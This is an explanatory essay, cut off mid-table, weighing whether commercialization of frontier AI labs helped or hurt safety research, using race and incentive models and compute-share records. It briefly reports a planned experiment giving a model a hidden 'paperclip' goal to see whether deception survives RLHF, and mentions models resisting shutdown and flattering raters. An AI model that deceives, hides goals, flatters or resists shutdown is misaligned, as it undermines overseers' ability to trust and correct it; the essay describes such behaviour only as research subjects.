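# Whether commercialization of frontier AI labs strengthened or weakened AI safety research

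## How frontier labs became businesses, and what counts as stronger safety research

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three began as research organisations funded by grants or investment, and now build and sell competing products. This change is usually called commercialization.

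These companies also employ people who study how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. People disagree about how commercialization has affected that research. Defenders of commercialization point out that revenue pays for safety teams, and that products in use yield data no laboratory study could. Critics answer that product competition takes staff, computing power and testing time away from safety work, and favours research that also improves products. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by "stronger" safety research.

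### From research organisations to product companies

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "free from financial obligations", and its donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. By March 2019, OpenAI (2019) had decided to scale up much faster than planned and estimated that computing power and staff would cost billions of dollars. It set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with any further returns going to the non-profit. The new company had about 100 staff and no commercial products. Its leaders hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

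At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, describing it as a free research preview to collect users' feedback (OpenAI, 2022). A million people signed up within about a week.

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the non-profit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Fortune (2025) reported that the accompanying deal with Microsoft lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit (now the OpenAI Foundation) appoints the company's directors and owned 26% of it when the conversion closed. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. They all hold ordinary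 stock that gains value in proportion to the company's success, so the old cap on returns is gone.

Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI in 2021. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and raised $124 million for research on making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. It had no product for about two years, but it never planned to be a pure research institute. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2021 as saying the goal was to build more capable and reliable systems and then deploy them "in a way that benefits people". Its Claude models reached the market in early 2023, a few months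 after ChatGPT.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trading began on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The shares fell as low as $73.85 within a week, then rose to a record $122.18 on 3 December, valuing the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

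DeepMind, which started in 2010, had a commercial owner much earlier, as Google bought it in 2014 (SiliconANGLE, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups*, 2023). Its role inside Google changed after ChatGPT. On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, the Brain team, to form Google DeepMind. In a letter to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked for "greater speed", spoke of delivering research and products together, and added a vice-president of product to his leadership team. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

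Anthropic's accounts show most clearly how fast the business side grew. The first three figures below come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and the last from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion |

Nine months of 2026 brought in roughly 800 times as much as the whole of 2023. Sales did not cover costs for most of that time, though. The operating loss for 2025 alone was $8.06 billion, well above the year's revenue. So the claim that customers pay for safety research needs some care: up to 2025, it was mostly investors who paid, in the expectation of customers. (OpenAI is still privately held. The figure of $50 billion in annualised revenue in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* goes back to a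 single unnamed source.)

### What counts as safety research

Safety research is work meant to find, understand or reduce serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents or the system's own behaviour. Alignment research is the part of it meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

Labs have not always defined safety research the same way. In 2019 OpenAI described its safety staff as working to align systems with human values, which covers only alignment research. Yet the same announcement listed "malicious humans subverting deployed systems" among the company's concerns. Someone who studies how criminals might misuse a model does safety research under a broad definition but not under one limited to alignment, so the choice of definition can greatly change a count of safety researchers.

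Product safety work also gets counted as safety research. It keeps a commercial product within its rules, for example by filtering content and enforcing bans on abusive accounts. It overlaps with safety research but need not produce new knowledge. An engineer who adjusts a filter so that a chatbot stops giving out instructions for explosives is doing product safety work. If she then investigates why such filters fail against determined attackers, and learns something that holds for other models too, she is doing safety research.

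Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how blurred the border gets. In RLHF, people rank several answers from a model, and a learning algorithm then rewards the model for producing answers similar to the highly ranked ones. The technique came out of alignment research, where it appealed to researchers because people can often recognise the behaviour they want even when nobody can write a rule for it. In 2021, Anthropic listed "Learning from Human Preferences" next to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among its founding team's earlier research.

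RLHF also turned out to be a large part of what made chatbots usable. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, a mass-market product, to reduce harmful, untruthful or biased output, as *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* explains. OpenAI advertised that the model could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests. Answering follow-up questions is a product feature, rejecting inappropriate requests is a safety feature, and admitting mistakes is plausibly both. DeepMind had meanwhile used human feedback to train Sparrow, a research prototype chatbot that it decided not to release, citing security, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

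A sensible rule is to count work as safety research if it tries to discover how AI systems go wrong or how to prevent it, even if a product also benefits. Polishing the tone of the next release wouldn't count. This is more sensible than counting all RLHF work, which would make commercialization look very good for safety even though a company selling a chatbot would have paid for most of that work anyway. Excluding all RLHF work would be no better, because it would leave out studies of how RLHF fails, for instance by teaching a model to flatter the people who rate it. An outsider can apply the rule to a published paper, but applying it to a payroll or a computing budget is much harder.

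### Five meanings of "stronger"

Even with the definition settled, "stronger safety research" could refer to any of these:

- the total amount of it, in money, staff, computing power or finished studies
- the safety share, meaning safety research as a fraction of all the lab's research
- the choice of topics, and in particular whether researchers can work on a serious danger when no product would benefit
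- the freedom to publish, including results that embarrass the lab or help a competitor
- influence on release decisions: whether a bad finding can delay, change or stop a product

The early history touches on the last two. OpenAI promised in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. That was an easy promise for an organisation with nothing to sell, but it provides a standard for judging later publication practice. On release decisions, Sparrow is an example of a lab holding a system back. OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety practices across the company. OpenAI says the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's own board only as a non-voting observer. This could be read as keeping the committee independent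 of the business or as keeping it away from where business decisions are made, and the organisation chart alone can't settle which.

These five things can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab moves a group of researchers from long-range theory to testing models that are about to ship. The researchers probably gain influence over releases, because the launch now waits for their results. But their choice of topics narrows, and they may publish less because their findings now describe an unreleased product. People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about whether the lab's safety research got stronger. Those who care most about near-term accidents will tend to say it did, while those who think the hard theoretical problems are the ones that matter will tend to say it didn't.

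The reverse case is a lab with no products, which is roughly what OpenAI was in 2019. Researchers at such a lab can study and publish what they like, but a veto over releases has little effect because the lab hardly releases anything.

The amount and share of safety research are the easiest to quantify, so they tend to dominate the argument. The research's influence on releases probably bears most directly on protecting people, but it is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

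### Amount against share

In a hypothetical example, a lab spends 100 units a year on research, 20 of them on safety. A few years later, the lab has become a business. Its total research spending has grown tenfold, to 1,000 units, and the share spent on safety has fallen from 20% to 6%. Safety research now gets 60 units, three times as much as before.

The amount of safety research is its share of all research multiplied by the total, so when the share fell to 0.3 times its earlier level and the total grew tenfold, the amount tripled (0.3 × 10 = 3). The share could have fallen to 2% before the amount began to shrink. All other research grew from 80 units to 940, nearly twelve times as much. So both a defender of the lab who says safety research tripled and a critic who says the lab's priorities moved sharply away from it are right.

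Which of them has the better point depends on how fast the need for safety research grew. If the main problem is one that researchers only have to solve once, the need has not changed and tripling the effort is very good news. If every new capability brings its own dangers to study, the need grows more or less in step with total research. In that case the work covers only three tenths as much of the need as it used to, which matches the fall in its share of research. If the need has tripled, the work covers as much of it as before. Prices matter too. If an experiment on a current model costs five times what one on an old model did (also an invented figure), a tripled budget buys fewer experiments than before.

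Nobody has a good measure of how much safety research is needed, but the labs concede that the need could grow faster than they can meet it. Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that new models could develop so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in the same article. Anthropic also described only a possibility, and it gave no estimate of how far safety research lags today.

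### The counterfactual problem

Even if all five measures had improved between 2021 and 2026, that would not show that commercialization improved them. Showing that would require comparing what happened with what would have happened had the labs not become businesses, and nobody can observe this counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison uses the past as a substitute, which works only if nothing else that affects the measures changed in the meantime.

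Several changes could each have pushed a lab to do more safety research even if it had never sold anything. Models became far more capable, which gave safety researchers more to study. For example, there is little point in testing whether a model resists shutdown until it can make a plan and carry it out. Governments also took a closer interest. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its conversion, and Taylor wrote that the company made several changes as a result. The public grew worried too. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AI arguably helped data-centre sceptics to a sweeping win in the 2026 US midterm elections.

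Adjusting for these other causes is difficult because they are partly effects of commercialization. Investors' money bought the computing power that made the models capable, and OpenAI gave this as its reason in 2019 for setting up a company. ChatGPT, a product, did much to make AI a public concern. An analyst who holds capability and public concern constant therefore removes part of the effect she wants to measure, but if she doesn't, she will credit or blame commercialization for changes that had other causes. It is also unclear when commercialization began. For DeepMind one could choose 2014 or 2023, and for OpenAI 2019 or 2022. Anthropic has no clear earlier period for comparison because it meant to deploy its systems from the start.

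The effect of commercialization also depends on the counterfactual. If OpenAI alone had remained a donor-funded non-profit, the race to sell chatbots might well have started anyway, since Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, in a test environment when ChatGPT came out, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI's safety researchers would then have had less money and weaker models to study, in an industry about as commercial as the real one. Compared with that scenario, commercialization looks fairly good for OpenAI's research. It looks much worse for safety overall if the alternative is that every lab stayed a research organisation, because models might then have improved more slowly and a smaller amount of safety research might have covered more of the need.

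## Arguments from incentives: why commerce might help or harm

Nobody can observe how the labs would have developed without products, so much of the debate rests on reasoning about incentives. The labs have made most of the arguments that commerce helps. The arguments that it does harm come from critics, a 2013 model of technology races and a 1991 theory of pay. All these arguments rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies, but they lead to predictions that evidence can support or undermine.

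### Why commerce might help

Commerce might help safety research by bringing in customers' money to pay for it. Up to 2025 this was more a hope than a reality for Anthropic, but that has begun to change. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. That profit is still tiny compared with investors' money. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and had nearly $132 billion in hand. Having money lets a company afford safety research but doesn't give it a reason to fund that research, so any such reason has to come from the other arguments.

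The most informative safety experiments may need the most capable models. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that some of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require work on large models. Anthropic holds that renting access to somebody else's model isn't enough for all this work, because researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or retrain it.

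Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". Vox watched his colleagues plan one such experiment, which an outsider with a customer account couldn't run. Evan Hubinger wanted to train a version of Claude with a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply ordinary RLHF and see whether the deception survived. Kaplan said either result would be interesting. If RLHF always removed the deception, researchers would learn that they already had a tool that works.

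OpenAI has since added, in *Built for broad benefit*, that sufficient progress on alignment will require AI systems working alongside its researchers. If so, a lab without a frontier model would lack AI research assistants as well as a model to study. But the same assistants can speed up every other kind of AI research, so this doesn't show that safety research would advance faster than the rest.

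The argument shows that somebody has to pay for frontier models, but not that it has to be customers. Anthropic remarked in 2023 that training one still cost far less than "big science" projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, which governments paid for. Public funding of that kind would be much harder now, because Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Vox also raised the suspicion that a company that needs billions has a strong incentive to believe that good research needs billions. The claim still looks right for experiments that retrain a model or examine its internals, but it is much weaker for theoretical work.

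OpenAI made a different argument in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It wanted to release successively more powerful systems and learn from each, so that society would never have only "one shot to get it right". Early systems would make mistakes while the stakes were fairly low, people and governments would have time to adapt, and the developer could correct its methods before the next release. Selling products is a natural way to do this, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that OpenAI's preference for hands-on experience fits its commercial strategy well.

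Whether deployment helps safety research depends largely on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Anthropic doubted this in *Core views*, because some problems might appear only once a system can deceive people, and the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. OpenAI conceded that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, for example if releases helped malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. It said it would then significantly change its plans, but gave no threshold. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, in The New Republic, reports that Anthropic has also told investors that some capabilities may come to light only after release. Deployment therefore probably teaches things that laboratory tests miss, but users bear part of the risk.

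Customers might also pay for safety directly. A firm that lets an AI system into its accounts wants it to follow instructions, and an unsafe product can be expensive for the seller. Anthropic's filing says the company may need to withdraw, retrain or modify models after an incident "at significant expense". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that labs may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation. But buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. Customers who use a model for bookkeeping wouldn't notice if it would also help a stranger make a pathogen. The incentive is therefore strongest for everyday failures that buyers can see, and weakest for rare disasters that fall on other people.

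Finally, a lab that leads on safety might prompt its rivals to do more safety work. *Core views* comes closest to this argument in its hope that other developers will invest in alignment research if they see that it makes models more valuable. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, Anthropic also makes a more defensive version of the argument, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. That version depends heavily on the word "regardless", and is weaker if Anthropic's own presence makes powerful AI come sooner.

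In a note titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found *Core views* unpersuasive for related reasons. Anthropic had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, and it had not discussed the large incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would all face.

People also dispute whether Anthropic meant to lead. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap to the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression they would release only "second-best" models and later dropped that plan without saying so. Whatever they promised, Anthropic no longer stays just behind the frontier.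 In late 2026 thezvi judged Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available.

### Why commerce might harm

The main worry is racing. Felstead quotes a 2019 definition of a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem: everyone would be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in their own interest to defect. Anthropic more or less described the temptation in its share filing, which Yeni Şafak quotes: its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster. The same article reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month delay for extra testing could thus be very costly. (The figure doesn't show how costly, since many customers would presumably have carried on with the older model.)

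Companies also find it harder than universities to agree on a slower pace. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product can look like an illegal restriction of output. Felstead argues that even the possibility of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating on safety. Thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

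Commerce might also crowd out safety research by taking up engineers and chips that could otherwise be used for safety experiments. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had about 5,300 staff and $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. That average doesn't show how much revenue one more product engineer would add, but it suggests why a manager might find it expensive to leave people on work that earns nothing. Anthropic also owes most of its payments for computing power regardless of how much it earns, which adds to the pressure. Crowding out is strongest when staff and chips are scarce, and weaker if revenue lets the lab hire more people and buy more chips.

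Managers may favour safety research that also has commercial value. Anthropic divides its safety work into "alignment capabilities", which means new methods for training better-behaved models, and "alignment science", which means finding out whether such methods work. It says the training methods are often economically valuable. A study that reveals a hidden flaw in one of them has less obvious commercial value.

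The argument most awkward for the labs is that successful safety research can itself speed up commercialization. RLHF, the training technique that made chatbots pleasant to use, is the usual example. Making an erratic model better behaved removes an obstacle to selling it. In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant has a 2% yearly chance of causing a serious accident at any one client, and only 100 clients will tolerate that risk, so the lab expects two accidents a year. Its safety team then halves the risk to 1%, and the number of clients grows to 300. The lab now expects three accidents a year, even though every client is safer. Profits from the 300 clients may then pay for a more capable model.

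Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2023, writing that it must make every effort to avoid safety-motivated research accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies. It nonetheless defended RLHF as safety research, partly because later methods built on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training by following written principles. How much harm RLHF did by speeding up deployment depends on when product teams would have found something similar anyway. If they would have needed only a few more months, the safety researchers brought the market forward by only that long.

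Safety work can also lend a company credibility. The State of AI describes Anthropic's warnings about its own technology as product differentiation, and says that this reputation attracted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has since left. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. A good reputation can attract talented people who then help build more powerful models. But a lab that has sold itself on safety also has more to lose from a scandal.

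### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed the worry about racing as a small mathematical model. They meant it to describe a single race to build the first very powerful AI, but thought it would also fit other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team's progress, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

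A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. *µ* measures how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. When *µ* = 1, dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

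Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In an example with two labs, A has a capability of 0.8, B has a capability of 0.5, and *µ* and *e* are both 1.

- **Neither lab knows any capability, even its own.** A lab that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which is 0.5 here. A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.
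- **Each lab knows only its own capability.** The equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(*en − e* + 1), or half of a lab's capability in this case. A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25. A wins by 0.4 to 0.25, with a 60% chance of disaster.
- **Both labs know both capabilities.** If A chose a safety level of 0.4, B could beat it by going just below 0.1. B would take that gamble, because at full enmity a win for A is worth nothing to B. If A chooses 0.3, its score is 0.5, and B can match that only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. So A settles on 0.3, which is its lead divided by *e*, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

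With enmity of 0.5, A could afford a safety level of 0.6 in the last case, since B would lose less by letting A win. The formulas also give the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. With *µ* still at 1, it comes out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
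| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them generally make disaster more likely, and knowing teams' capabilities doesn't reduce the risk. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. For example, with *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

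Today's labs probably come closest to the last column, since they can try one another's products and compare scores on public tests. In that column of the model, the smaller the leader's lead, the less safe it is. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the market lead for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

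A profitable market most likely attracts more teams, but its effect on enmity is harder to predict. In 2023 OpenAI said that the cap on its investors' returns reduced its incentive to "capture value without bound" and to deploy something catastrophically dangerous in the process. OpenAI has since removed the cap, which by its own reasoning removed one restraint. But Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they gain when it does well, and in the model this amounts to lower enmity. Companies that own shares in each other may well race less fiercely than hostile governments would.

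### What the race model leaves out

The safety level *s* represents the precautions taken in one project, not research. A lab that discovers an easier way to make models safe could take more precautions without falling behind, and its rivals could copy the method. The model doesn't include this, or a discovery like RLHF that makes a system both safer and more useful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, similarly argued that teams may need some safety just to build an AI that works in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator.

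The model also has only one race and one possible disaster, whereas real labs release AI systems every few months and have small accidents from which they, their customers and governments can learn. It has no customers who leave a careless company.

Suppose a team that causes a disaster pays a penalty on top of losing the prize. With two teams, full enmity (*µ* = 1) and neither team knowing its own or the other's capability, the original model gives a 50% chance of disaster. By the same balance of gain and loss, a penalty worth half the prize lowers this to about 17%, and a penalty as large as the prize lowers it to zero. A modest amount of liability could therefore in principle remove much of the risk that racing adds, but only if the lab expects to pay. A company can't pay more than it is worth, customers can't punish an accident if they never learn who caused it, and after a large enough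 catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect the penalty.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

The other model concerns how people divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a teacher whose students take exams that measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity hardly at all. If the school pays a bonus for exam results, the teacher has reason to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity, even if the school values both.

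Their formula for the best bonus shows when this matters. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and *B*₂ the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. Let *d* be the amount of effort on the unmeasured task that the worker gives up for each extra unit on the measured task. Then the best bonus rate is

(*B*₁ − *d × B*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²*k*).

The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measurement, and *k* is larger the less the worker responds to pay. A higher value of any of these makes a bonus less worthwhile.

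To apply this to a lab, suppose it can measure product work but not safety research. Suppose also that an extra hour of product work is worth 1, an extra hour of safety research is worth 2, and risk doesn't matter. If each hour of product work displaces half an hour of safety research, *d* is 0.5 and the best bonus for product work is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The lab shouldn't reward product results, even though they are valuable and easy to measure.

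Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme version for a building contractor. If the unmeasured part of the job is essential and the contractor can move effort freely between the parts, a fixed wage beats any bonus. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems true of many safety researchers.

AI labs can measure product success by revenue, users and scores on public tests. The best result of safety research may be a disaster that never happens, which nobody can count. The market therefore rewards a lab's executives strongly for product success and hardly at all for safety research. Executives can shield their staff from this to some extent. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which is a good argument for a separate safety team on fixed pay. But the executives still divide the chips and the hiring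 budget between the safety team and the product teams, and their own incentives still favor products.

Anthropic has tried to change its leaders' incentives through its corporate structure. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh interests other than those of its stockholders. A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. However, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and by thezvi's reading, they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The arrangement gives the company legal room to put safety before profit, but it doesn't make safety more profitable.

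The gloomy conclusion can fail in several ways. One is that product work may make safety research easier, which makes *d* negative in the formula. At *d* = −0.5, the best bonus in the example rises from 0 to 2. OpenAI believes that its own work often fits this case. It called the separation of safety from capabilities a "false dichotomy" and said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase, which is a stricter standard than requiring both to grow.

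Better measurement would also help. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, give managers a result they can reward. But safety researchers may then face the same problem as the teacher, working on passing the tests and neglecting dangers that no test covers. The incentive model also describes how one worker divides attention, whereas a growing lab can hire more people for both tasks, so strong rewards for products need not reduce the amount of safety research.

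### What each side predicts

Some observations fit both sides. A company whose revenue has multiplied should spend more on safety research whether or not its priorities have got worse, so a rise in spending alone is weak evidence that commerce helps. A safety method that also improves sales is ambiguous too, because it could show customers paying for safety or safety researchers helping the product to market. It is more useful to look at when precautions change. If racing is the main force, precautions should weaken when a rival is close behind and recover when the lead is comfortable. If customers and learning matter more, precautions should strengthen after incidents and as experience builds up, even in a close contest.

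| Evidence | If commerce helps | If commerce harms |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and compute | Safety research at least keeps its share as revenue grows | Its share falls, and product demands eat into compute that the lab promised to safety |
| Staff | Safety teams grow about as fast as the rest of the lab | Product and capability teams grow much faster |
| Publications | Labs publish more, including experiments that need frontier models | Labs hold back results that could embarrass them or help a rival |
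| Topics | Research on distant or unprofitable dangers grows too | Growth is mostly in work that improves products |
| Departures | Safety researchers leave at similar rates to their colleagues, for similar reasons | More of them leave, citing lost resources or influence |
| Testing before release | Tests become more thorough, and bad results delay launches | Testing time shrinks when a rival is about to launch |
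| Data from products | Use reveals dangers that earlier tests missed, and labs act on them | Labs use the data mainly to improve sales, and known failures recur |
| Commitments | Rivals copy the strictest lab | Labs loosen their rules when rivals don't match them |
| Comparisons between labs | More commercial labs do at least as much safety research for their size | More commercial labs do less for their size |

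## Spending and compute records

If commercialization helps, safety research should at least keep its share of a lab's money and computing power as revenue grows. Labs mostly don't publish the records needed to check this. The available evidence consists of a promise OpenAI made in 2023, one week of measurements at Anthropic, and the accounts Anthropic had to file before selling shares. Google DeepMind has no public figure, and its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't separately report what DeepMind spends on research, let alone on safety.

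### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the company had not kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips, and that the team's total never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had just written publicly that his researchers were sometimes "struggling for compute".

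Fortune's sources were anonymous, and their accounts don't establish how much compute the team received. The pledge also covered four years, so a slow start would not necessarily have broken it. But refusing the team's requests is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver the chips later, and the team has since been disbanded, so it can't receive the rest.

In a letter to US senators in summer 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement was about aligning superintelligent systems, while the letter's broader reading might also count work such as training a content filter for the next product.

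The letter made the promise easier to keep in that respect, but harder to keep by leaving out "secured to date". A fifth of all the computing power OpenAI has is far more than a fifth of what it had in mid-2023. The letter didn't say how much computing power safety work had used so far, so outsiders couldn't check either version of the promise.

The three missing words matter a lot because OpenAI grew so fast. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw, was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If OpenAI had secured roughly 0.2 gigawatts when it made the pledge, 20% of that is 0.04 gigawatts. Running all of it for safety would have taken about 7% of the company's capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. These percentages would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered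 but not received. They would be a quarter as large if "over four years" meant that OpenAI would spread one year's worth of that 20% across the whole period. Either way, OpenAI could have kept its original promise as worded while the safety share of its computing fell steeply.

### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as examples of what counted as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report three things: how much of their AI research is performed by AI, how well they oversee their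 AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

Anthropic called the figure conservative. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, when computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. The effect of this rule depends on how much mixed work there was. If 10% of the research computing had served both purposes equally and Anthropic had split it evenly, the safety share would have been 11%. The rule is a sensible guard against a lab overstating its safety work, but it probably excludes a good deal of work like RLHF from the safety share.

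Among research that AI agents carried out, the safety share was higher, at 12%. If the agents' computing is part of the same total and Anthropic counted safety the same way in both figures, the agents used at most half of all research computing, because 12% of half would account for safety's entire 6% share of the total. If they used a quarter, safety made up only 4% of the rest. The share is probably lower in the rest because it includes the training of large new models. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing power than such training.

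That also limits what we can learn from one week. Suppose safety work uses a steady 6 units of compute a week, and other research uses 94 while a big model is training. When the training run ends, other research drops to 44 units, and the safety share doubles to 12%, though safety work uses no more compute than before. A single week therefore gives a rough idea of scale, but not of whether the share was rising or falling. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for 2022 or 2023, when it was just starting to sell products.

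Computing power is also a partial measure of safety effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Theorists use almost no computing power, so a lab that employed many of them on safety could devote a large share of its staff to safety but only a small share of its computing power.

Anthropic made these measurements itself. It plans to publish them regularly and to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. It expects the numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down together.

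### Why the two percentages can't be compared

OpenAI's promised 20% and Anthropic's 6% differ in almost every respect, so they don't show that OpenAI promised over three times what Anthropic delivers.

| | OpenAI, 20% | Anthropic, 6% |
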